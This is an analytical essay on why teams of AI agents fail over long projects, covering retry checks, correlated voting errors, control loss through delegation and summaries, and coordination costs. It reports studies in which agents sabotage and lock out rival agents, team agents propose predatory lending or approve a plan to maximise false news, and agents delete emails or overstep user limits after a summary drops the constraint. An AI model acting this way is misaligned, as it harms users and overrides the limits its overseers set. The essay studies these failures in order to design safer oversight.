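| 99.9% | 99.98% | 97% | 1.23 |

Even with the strictest check, the extra attempts add less than a quarter to the work, not counting the checking itself. Retrying a whole long task can take far more. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, calculated that an agent with a five-hour half-life would need 65,536 attempts, on average, to complete an 80-hour task once. At the prices Stakenborg assumed, those attempts would cost $124 million, for work that a person would do for $12,000. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes the one successful attempt among tens of thousands of failures.

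The quality of the check matters more than the length of the pieces, as long as the pieces are shorter than the horizon. With a check that catches 90% of errors, a team working in very short pieces performs as if its agents had a horizon of 270 hours instead of 27. The project would then have about an 8% chance of success, compared with about 6% for eight-hour pieces, 3% for 27-hour pieces, and one in 2,700 for 100-hour pieces. To have a 50% chance with eight-hour pieces, the team needs a check that catches about 97.6% of errors.

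These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The hazard is constant, and pieces fail independently of one another.
- A single bad piece ruins the project, and nobody finds it later.
- Good pieces always fit together, and no handoff loses anything.
- The check never rejects good work, and it is equally likely to catch any bad piece.
- A new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one.

The second assumption is too pessimistic for many projects, because teams often find and repair old mistakes. The third is too optimistic. If each of the 124 handoffs had a 1% chance of losing something essential, the 75% in the table would fall to 22%.

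The chance of success also depends on how the hazard changes during a task. On Hamilton's curve with k = 0.6, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and an undivided project has about one chance in 425 of succeeding, much better than the 2^−37 under a constant hazard. Dividing the project without checks lowers the chance to 2^−60, because each new agent starts in the risky early part of its task. Checks that catch 90% of bad pieces raise it to 0.8%, and checks that catch 99% raise it to 61%. If the hazard rises during a task, dividing the project helps even without checks. With k = 2, close to Zhao's median estimate for the leading models in METR's newer data, dividing raises the chance from 2^−1372 to about one in 2,000. In all these cases, the team still needs good checks to have a realistic chance of finishing.

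### When retrying makes things worse

A check that rejects good work might seem merely wasteful, since the agent can try again. But each unnecessary attempt is another chance for a bad piece to get through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a good piece passes with probability g and a bad one with probability f, then however many attempts the agent makes, the accuracy of accepted work cannot exceed

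gq / (gq + f(1 − q))

The worked example sets g to one, which means the check accepts every good piece. If the check still caught 90% of bad pieces but also rejected half of the good ones, the project's chance of success would fall from 6% to 0.4%.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a set of automatic checks on the work of coding agents. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two passed incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. One defect that passed incorrect work was a rule that gave full marks for getting 90% of the cases right, so a set of 13 circuit designs could pass even if one was provably wrong.

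Retries also tend to concentrate on the pieces of work where they are most likely to let an error through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models attempt short programming problems repeatedly, then tested the programs that passed basic tests more thoroughly. Problems that needed many attempts were usually harder, and programs that passed after many attempts were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong programs that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. Weaker models produced more false passes, and for some of them no number of attempts could match a single attempt by a strong model.

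The worked example assumes that every piece is equally hard, but agents succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. Iyengar cites a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

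In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at 81.4% of the pieces and always fails at the rest. If it retries each piece until it passes the check, bad work eventually passes on every piece the agent can't do, and the project's chance of success is back to 2^−37. This happens with any imperfect check. A team can avoid it by limiting attempts and then changing something, such as giving the piece to a stronger model or dividing the work differently.

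### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers met a similar problem in early computers, whose parts often failed. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine made of unreliable parts could be as reliable as its designer wanted. His solution relied on voting, with three copies of a component doing the same calculation and another part passing on whichever answer at least two of them gave. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For copies that fail 1% of the time, this is about 0.03%.

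But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails 1% of the time, so does the machine, however many copies vote. Von Neumann's solution was to avoid relying on any single part. The machine would carry each signal on a large bundle of wires and take the value on most of the wires as the signal. After each operation, many small voting parts would each sample a few wires and produce a new bundle with fewer errors. As long as the parts failed rarely enough, larger bundles could make the machine as reliable as anyone wanted, although his bundles needed thousands of wires. A team of agents with a single final reviewer has the same weakness as a machine with a single vote counter.

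*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to language models. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that got one move in a thousand wrong would make more than a thousand mistakes.

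Their system, MAKER, gave each move to agents that did nothing else. Each agent received the overall strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and replied with the next move and the new position. MAKER collected independent replies until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the right one wins with probability

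p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A small increase in k, the required lead in votes, makes a large difference over a million moves. If the agents were right 99% of the time, a lead of three would give a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without error, and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need just a few more votes per move.

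The researchers used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a lead of three. MAKER threw out replies that were in the wrong format or unusually long. About 10% of the long replies were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of the others. It solved the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

The puzzle is unusual because an agent needs to know only the current positions of the disks, not the earlier moves or mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows how much MAKER depends on this. In its model, a chain of a million steps succeeds only if the loss at each handoff is around one in a million or less, however well the agents vote. An agent repairing a booking website cannot hand over its work so completely, because the finished code does not record that a database change once broke the invoices.

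Voting also requires that correct answers match, as they do in the puzzle, where each move has one right answer. Two good programs for the same job may share hardly any lines. As each agent takes on more steps, exact agreement becomes so rare that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, and they consider it an open question how many important problems agents could divide this finely.

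### Votes that fail together

Von Neumann's calculation assumed that parts fail independently, although he acknowledged that real failures depend on one another. That dependence is the main objection to checking agents with other agents. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy gets a problem wrong, the next is likely to get it wrong too.

Anchan and Sen calculated how much this limits voting. In their main example, each agent is wrong with probability ε, which is less than one half. With probability ρ, a common cause gives all the agents the same result, and otherwise they err independently. As the number of voters grows, the independent errors cancel out but the shared ones remain. The chance that the vote is wrong approaches

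ρε

and no number of additional votes can reduce it further. If agents are wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.12, the floor is about 0.7%. A chain of 100 such steps would succeed only about half the time, even with a thousand votes on each step.

The floor can also be higher for the same correlation. In general, it is the share of steps on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share on which the chances are exactly equal. The error rate and the correlation only tell us that it is no greater than

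ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (1/2 − ε)²)

In the example, this limit is 3.1%, which would leave the 100-step chain with less than a 5% chance of success. These formulas treat all wrong answers as if they were the same answer. If wrong answers differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

Models often make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a majority vote can catch. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions and found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the agreement somewhat because they offer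 only a few wrong options.

Mixing models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely than weak ones to make the same mistakes as each other. Two models from companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder for other models to catch.

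Even MAKER had some trouble of this kind. When the researchers tried the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times, but in the full puzzle the first two replies were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding badly formatted replies removed many of these paired errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle, for no obvious reason. On some steps of a real project, the agents' most common answer might be a shared mistake, and more voting would then make the team more likely to choose it.

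### Agents that make the same choices

Copies of a model also make similar choices when there is no right answer. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on its computer-game project, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

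A duplicated branch name does little harm, but it is more dangerous when agents all make the same bad decision at the same time. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no way to coordinate, many of them wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

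Discussion does not reliably correct a shared mistake either. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups have the same weakness because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Agreement among subagents is therefore weaker evidence for an orchestrator if they have talked to one another than if they worked separately.

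### Models that review their own kind

A reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong, not produce the right answer, so it might catch mistakes it would have made itself. But according to Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six out of eight AI judges. Adding judges can even lower the quality of accepted work, when a majority vote increases the share of bad answers that pass by a larger factor than the share of good ones that pass. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions, so a team cannot assume that a larger panel is safer.

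Models may also judge work too generously when it resembles their own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models gave higher scores to their own summaries than to other summaries that human readers considered equally good. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how often a reviewing agent misses errors in a long project.

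If a reviewer shares even a few of the worker's faults, a good check can lose most of its benefit. In Anchan and Sen's model, a reviewer catches none of the errors whose cause it shares with the worker. If it catches 99% of the other errors, and one error in ten has a shared cause, it catches only 89% overall. That would cut the 1,000-hour project's chance of success from 75% to 5%.

Adding a second reviewer has the same problem. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of bad pieces catch 99% between them. If the second finds only half of what the first missed, they catch 95%, and the project succeeds 24% of the time. A team that multiplies the reviewers' miss rates to estimate its safety will be far too confident.

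Anchan and Sen suggest that a reviewer with a fresh context window is less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes than the worker is when it checks itself. They cite earlier research in which models that rechecked their own answers without new information usually made the same mistake. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it. A fresh context also does not prevent mistakes that come from training. A reviewer can avoid some of these by using evidence the worker did not have, such as by running the program on real bookings instead of rereading the code.

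### Independent review among people

People's errors are not independent either. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Individual versions were quite reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Even AI agents with entirely different training would find some of the same things hard, so using copies of one model is not the only reason agents make the same errors.

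Organizations also struggle to keep reviewers independent. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. When the rules required a second check, only about 1% of checks were independent. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect, for example by mentioning the dose she had calculated. The required checks had no clear effect on errors. A reviewing agent that reads the worker's explanation before looking at the work is in much the same position as the second nurse.

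A scaffold can enforce independent review more easily than a hospital can. It can give the reviewer the requirements and the finished piece, but withhold the worker's explanation until the reviewer has reached a verdict. Without the explanation, the reviewer will take longer to understand the piece and may object to choices that had good reasons, so the explanation is still useful afterwards.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow warned that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. He argued that each added safeguard makes a system more complicated, and that small failures in a complicated system can combine in ways nobody foresaw. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of the metal plating its designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Checks on agents can cause similar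 trouble. If many agents retry failed pieces at once, they may overload the test system the whole team depends on, much as Anthropic's agents overloaded the job queue.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and came to a similar view. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, he described three ways extra safeguards can fail. They can share a weakness, as the two rubber seals in each booster joint of the space shuttle Challenger did when both stiffened in the cold. People can shirk, because each guard assumes another will notice an intruder. Or an organization can overcompensate by taking greater risks once it feels protected.

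Nobody knows whether agents shirk when they expect a reviewer to follow them. Overcompensation seems more likely, since the people who run a team of agents have good reason to give it longer and harder pieces once its work keeps passing. They can guard against this by measuring what share of faults the check catches. If a manager plants 100 known faults among the pieces and the reviewers find 90, the true catch rate is probably near 90%, at least for faults of that kind. The manager would learn much less from planting 10 faults and seeing all of them found, because a check that catches 90% of faults would find all 10 about a third of the time.

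The most independent checks do not depend on another agent's opinion. Barring faults in the checker itself, a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, even if the agents that wrote the proof all think alike. Tests of a program's behaviour are weaker, as Stroebl and colleagues found, but running them gives a team evidence that none of its agents had. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for projects whose pieces can be checked in these ways as they are finished, and much less plausible where the only check on an agent's work is a similar agent's opinion. Even a perfect check on a piece only compares it with its instructions, which may no longer match what the customer wanted.

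## Authority and purpose in a chain of delegation

Premise 5 is that a project keeps its purpose as it passes through the levels of delegation. Suppose a hotel asks a team of agents to make bookings easier to cancel, because guests keep phoning for help. The orchestrator turns this into an assignment to reduce phone calls about cancellations, and a subagent removes the phone number from the cancellation page. Calls fall and every test passes, but guests now find it harder to cancel. A reviewer would catch this only if they knew what the hotel originally asked for.

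### Williamson's control-loss model

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this problem in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, and wrote it as a. Control loss is the share that fails to survive. If a is the same throughout a hierarchy, the share of the leader's intention that reaches level n is

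a^(n−1)

A company with seven levels, counting the leader as the first, has six steps at which something can be lost. If 90% survives each step, about 53% reaches the bottom (0.9^6).

Williamson expected control loss even when subordinates worked hard and wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. His evidence, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one of Bartlett's examples, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognizable cat. People who passed on written passages in the same way changed names, numbers and even conclusions, yet often believed they had kept everything important.

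Reports also lose information on their way up. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator told a subagent to find economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The subagent could not open a page because the site did not allow automated visitors, but this information never reached the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

A flatter hierarchy has fewer steps, but its managers have less time for each subordinate. Suppose a company has 4,096 workers at the bottom. If every manager has four subordinates, the company needs seven levels and 53% of the leader's intention survives, whereas with 16 subordinates per manager it needs only four levels and 73% survives. The taller hierarchy does equally well only if closer supervision raises *a*, the share that survives each step, from 0.9 to about 0.95. An orchestrator faces a similar choice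 because all its subagents' reports have to fit in one context window.

Control loss reduces the gains from growth but does not prevent it. In Williamson's model, an extra level multiplies useful output by *a* times the number of subordinates per manager. If *a* is 0.9 and each manager has four subordinates, useful output rises by a factor of 3.6 while the workforce roughly quadruples. A company stops growing when another level would cost more than it adds. According to Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, no American business had more than ten levels at the time of the research. In data on 784 large American manufacturers, Canbäck found that diseconomies of scale reduced growth and profitability, while economies of scale increased them.

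In the model, all intentions are interchangeable, which is reasonable when each part of the work adds value on its own. A sales force that does 53% of what its director wants may still be profitable. This does not work when the parts depend on each other, because an airliner is unusable if the missing 47% includes the landing gear.

The formula also assumes that each worker hears only from the level above. In 1980, the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that effective monitoring could limit errors, letting organizations grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. But workers don't need a faithful copy if they can read the original, and a scaffold can easily put the customer's request in every agent's context window. It can't include what the customer assumed and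 never wrote down.

### Authority, audits and shared values

One way companies limit control loss is through authority, which Simon defined as a worker's willingness to let a boss choose what the worker does, within an accepted range. Employees with conflicting instructions can take the dispute to a superior whose decision they all accept. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Simon criticized economists who tried to explain organizations without authority, coordination and identification. He used "identification" to mean that employees adopt the organization's goals as their own.

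Companies also audit work, but an auditor needs something to measure. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, classified work by whether managers understand the process and whether they can measure the result. In a tin-can factory, a supervisor who sees the machines running correctly knows good cans are coming out. The owner of a fashion boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses, but can count how many sell. A research laboratory has neither option, because nobody knows which steps lead to a discovery, and the discovery's value may take decades to appear. It has to rely on what Ouchi called *clan* control, which means choosing people whose long training has given them the right values and then largely trusting them.

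Ouchi thought clans could not cope with high turnover or a very mixed workforce. Copies of one model come and go constantly, but they all have the same training, so clan control might suit them better than it suits most employees. They share only a general standard of conduct, though, so each new copy still has to learn the purpose of a particular project from its context window.

Pay and reputation are harder to transfer to agents. A bonus motivates employees because they can spend it later, and a good reputation helps them get their next job, but an agent usually stops when its assignment ends. Xian and colleagues noted that an agent's incentives come from its reward function. Anthropic adds that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) leaves the question of how designers could adapt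 audits, reputation systems and tournaments to agents for future research. An operator can already record which models do good work and stop using the others, which improves the choice of workers but doesn't give any agent a reason to try harder.

### Naming an accountable agent

Many companies also record who answers for what, for example in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for doing a piece of work, who is accountable for the result, and whom the team should consult or inform. Normally only one person is accountable. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the accountable label to a team's chair, to its critic or to nobody, while keeping the agents' roles and models the same.

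The label mattered only when the software used it to decide which agent wrote the final answer. In one such method, moving the label from the chair to the critic meant that a DeepSeek model wrote the answer instead of GLM-5.2. The score on a set of reading questions rose from 0.34 to 0.42 in one group of tests and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another, with a gain in every repeat. When the method always had the chair write the answer, the ranking of the three arrangements changed from one repeat to the next. Each test had only ten questions and three repeats, and the best place for the label varied with the models.

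The experiment shows that a label in a configuration file is not enough to make an agent accountable. An accountable employee usually has some power over the work and something to lose if it goes wrong, but this label gave an agent power only where the work passed through that agent. The results don't show whether agents take more care when they know they are accountable. When the team voted or debated, the software never read the label, so the label could not have affected the agents.

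### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic tested what happens when nobody has the authority to settle a dispute. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Agents built on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

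The models differed in how they ended the conflict. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, or it never ended. In some episodes with other models, all but one agent gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that every agent agreed to, although in some of these an agent had first locked the others out and then relented. Agents that made peace often apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene.

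A truce may not preserve the project's purpose. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. One agent, which was supposed to use Rust, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Speed may also have been the wrong thing to compare, since a manager might have preferred a slower language that the company's programmers already knew.

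The experiment shows that agents can't be relied on to recognize conflicting instructions as a mistake by the people who issued them. Employees in a company would probably have discovered the contradiction in one conversation and asked their manager. The three agents had no common superior, so the experiment is not evidence that hierarchies fail.

### Teams that drop an unstated standard

A team can also lose sight of a standard that none of its members dispute. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client with a business problem. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In two further tasks, an AI software team built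 a program to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

The tasks put the business goal in conflict with ethics. For example, false news stories drew more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. AI graders scored the proposals for business value and adherence to Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The researchers scored the software by running it and counting outcomes such as false articles and missed sepsis cases.

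With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit from consumer lending. A single agent recognized that targeting the most profitable borrowers would be predatory and proposed financial health programmes instead, scoring 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. According to Shen and colleagues, the team proposed identifying customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, scoring 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

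Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also gave the teams lower ethics scores, an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the tasks into narrow pieces, and any constraint they left out of a piece tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to search the web or forecast finances did not. Second, the concerns that were raised failed to spread. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and stopped including those colleagues. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced ranking method, yet approved another agent's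 plan to maximize false news.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
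| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The teams' business advantage nearly vanished in those tasks too, so the advantage had probably come largely from doing things a single agent would not do. The gap in the news task did not shrink. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. Teams of agents therefore don't necessarily behave worse than their members, but a developer can't establish that a team is safe by testing one agent.

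Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar pattern in a simulated company. Each agent behaved reasonably in its own role, but the company's records became false. An agent working alone in the same scenario kept them accurate. The essay suggests giving one agent the job of tracking the true state of affairs.

### Instructions that disappear in summaries

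The handoff experiments found that compaction loses little on short tasks, but they measured whether code passed its tests. An agent can pass every test and still break a rule about how to do the work. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

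In a larger set of tests, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The tests were difficult because the instruction typically appeared once, at the start of a record of about 100,000 tokens. On one set of records, the better methods kept about 90% when the record was a tenth as long.

Losses were smaller in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints users had set in 44 real coding sessions and found that about 81% survived compaction. But instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as instructions about what to build. On a separate benchmark, the loss grew with each compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules against cheating each time, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

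Williamson's formula can be used to estimate roughly how many constraints would survive a long project. If each summary kept 81% of the remaining constraints, 35% would be left after five summaries. The true share may well be higher, because a constraint that survives the first summary is probably more prominent and so more likely to survive later ones.

Summarizing is dangerous when it drops the user's limits on what an agent may do. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared summaries that kept these limits with summaries that omitted them. Agents never overstepped the limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out.

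A handoff can also mention a constraint without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies handoffs in which a reviewing agent had correctly identified a reason to stop. In one example, an agent must not send a document to a supplier until the security team approves it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, so the next agent acknowledges the problem but still asks to send the document.

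When the handoff repeated the reviewer's finding in full, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, the finding lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% led to a forbidden action. Repeated summarizing weakened the finding in 97.2% of cases, but fewer (31.9%) led to a forbidden action. The test was somewhat harsh, because the researchers had told the receiving agents to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of its caveats. The repeated summaries came from a single response that simulated several stages, not from a chain of separate agents.

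Both studies found fairly simple remedies. Wang and colleagues extracted the user's constraints into a separate list and attached it to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints. Sun and colleagues restored the full description of the problem to handoffs that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time, and the forbidden actions stopped. In a related test, an explicit label with an instruction to stop prevented forbidden actions, but mentioning the missing approval hardly helped. A good handoff should therefore include an instruction such as "do not send this until the security team approves it", rather than only a note that approval is outstanding.

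### Whether another level helps

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that institutional structure can produce reliable results from unreliable agents, as separating duties does in companies. Software can enforce the separation by controlling what each agent sees, as it can for independent reviewers. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* is more cautious. It found that the failures in 1,642 records of agents at work fit almost perfectly into the general problems that every organization has to solve, but it leaves open which solutions suit agents.

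The opposing view follows from Williamson's formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the formula to agents and calculates that if each step loses 3% of the user's intention, five steps lose 14% and ten lose 26%. The 3% is an illustrative assumption. The actual loss could be far smaller for a written specification and far larger for a prohibition mentioned once.

Experiments give little support to the idea that a chain of command is enough. Shen and colleagues varied the structure of 90 AI consultancies and found that hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, although structure mattered little overall. In Anthropic's computer-game experiment, appointing one agent as chief executive also made little difference. These teams were fairly small. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues,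 2026) found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse models' biases, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size. Tests on ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand would behave.

An extra manager who only rewords instructions adds another step at which they can change, but a reviewer who compares the finished work with the customer's original request can recover some of what the chain has lost. In the seven-level example, 47% of the leader's intention is missing at the bottom. If a reviewer notices 80% of the missing part and the team can repair it, the surviving share rises from 53% to about 91%, roughly what would remain after a single step.

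Limiting each agent's permissions also helps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that no agent should receive wider authority than the agent that delegated to it. An agent without permission to delete emails can't delete them, even if its summary leaves out an instruction. But permissions only prevent certain actions, and the subagent in the hotel example was presumably allowed to edit the page. To catch that mistake, a reviewer has to know why the hotel wanted the change, and if the reason isn't in the request, someone has to ask the hotel.

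## When a team does better than one worker

Premise 6 is that the gain from dividing the work exceeds the overhead of coordinating it. Even if the other five premises hold, one worker might do the job better alone. "Better" can mean that a team of agents finishes sooner than a single agent, does more accurate work with the same amount of computing, or does more accurate work only because it uses more computing. Some of the disagreement about AI teams comes from comparing results based on different meanings of "better".

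### The cost of coordination

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known account of this cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has

n(n − 1)/2

channels of communication. Ten workers have 45 channels and eighty have 3,160, so eight times the workers need seventy times the channels. New members also take up the time of the people who train them. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

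Suppose every pair of people in a team has a channel, and each channel takes up 1% of the time of both people it connects. In a team of ten, everyone loses 9% of their time, and the team does the work of about nine undisturbed people. In a team of eighty, everyone loses 79%, and the team does the work of about 17, the same as a team of 21. Now suppose the eighty people form eight groups of ten, and only the leaders talk across groups. They need 388 channels and do the work of about 72 people. A manager can save this time when a project is near-decomposable, but only if the work doesn't need the other 2,772 channels.

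The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made coordination the main limit on specialization in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). Adam Smith had thought that the limit was the size of the market. Becker and Murphy pointed out that large cities have many doctors with the same narrow specialty, so the market could support finer specialization than it does. In their model, output per worker in a team of n specialists is

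y(n) = B(n) − C(n)

A team should grow until another specialist would add as much to the burden of coordination as to the benefit of specialization. Xian and colleagues suggest testing AI agents in a similar way, by comparing two designs that differ by one agent.

The benefit B comes from different sources in a team of copies than in a team of people. People gain from specializing because time spent learning one trade can't be spent learning another. A copy of a model already has every skill the other copies have, so giving it a narrower job does not make it more skilled. The gain has to come from shorter contexts, parallel work, or second opinions, which correlated errors make less valuable. The cost C also differs. Anthropic observes that human organizations may spend a long time in meetings to agree on a direction before they start, whereas passing on context takes an agent about as much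 effort as acting on it.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of agents that build web applications, looked for the best team size. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. But tokens per agent is a poor measure of a team's output, so a team of eight may not build the best software.

### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave a name to the gap between what a group could do and what it does. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), he wrote that

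actual productivity = potential productivity − losses due to faulty process

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities. Steiner's standard example was an old French rope-pulling experiment, in which eight men pulling together produced about half the total force they produced pulling separately. Some of the loss came from the men pulling at slightly different moments, and some probably came from their trying less hard.

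Groups can also gain from working together, though this may depend on the task. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and rules restricted who could live with or near whom. The researchers made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules, but kept everything else the same. Some participants then worked in groups and others alone.

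On the complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and scored more points for the time they took than the most efficient individuals. On the simple problems, they were neither as fast nor as efficient as that. The gains from interaction began to outweigh the process losses at a moderate level of complexity. Even so, the highest-scoring individuals found better solutions than the groups did. An employer who cared only about quality, and could easily tell which solution was best, might have done better to have several people work separately.

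AI teams have process losses too. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, each of four agents held a decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts hardly ever chose wrongly, so nearly all the groups' mistakes were process loss. A group could succeed only if an agent realized that its own fact mattered and the others believed it over an apparent consensus.

Simply making agents more trusting would not solve this. In a related test, Anthropic had agents choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. When the lies were frequent, Sonnet models chose the right route about 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. This is another reason for subagents to send their orchestrator evidence it can check.

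### The case for one agent on the same budget

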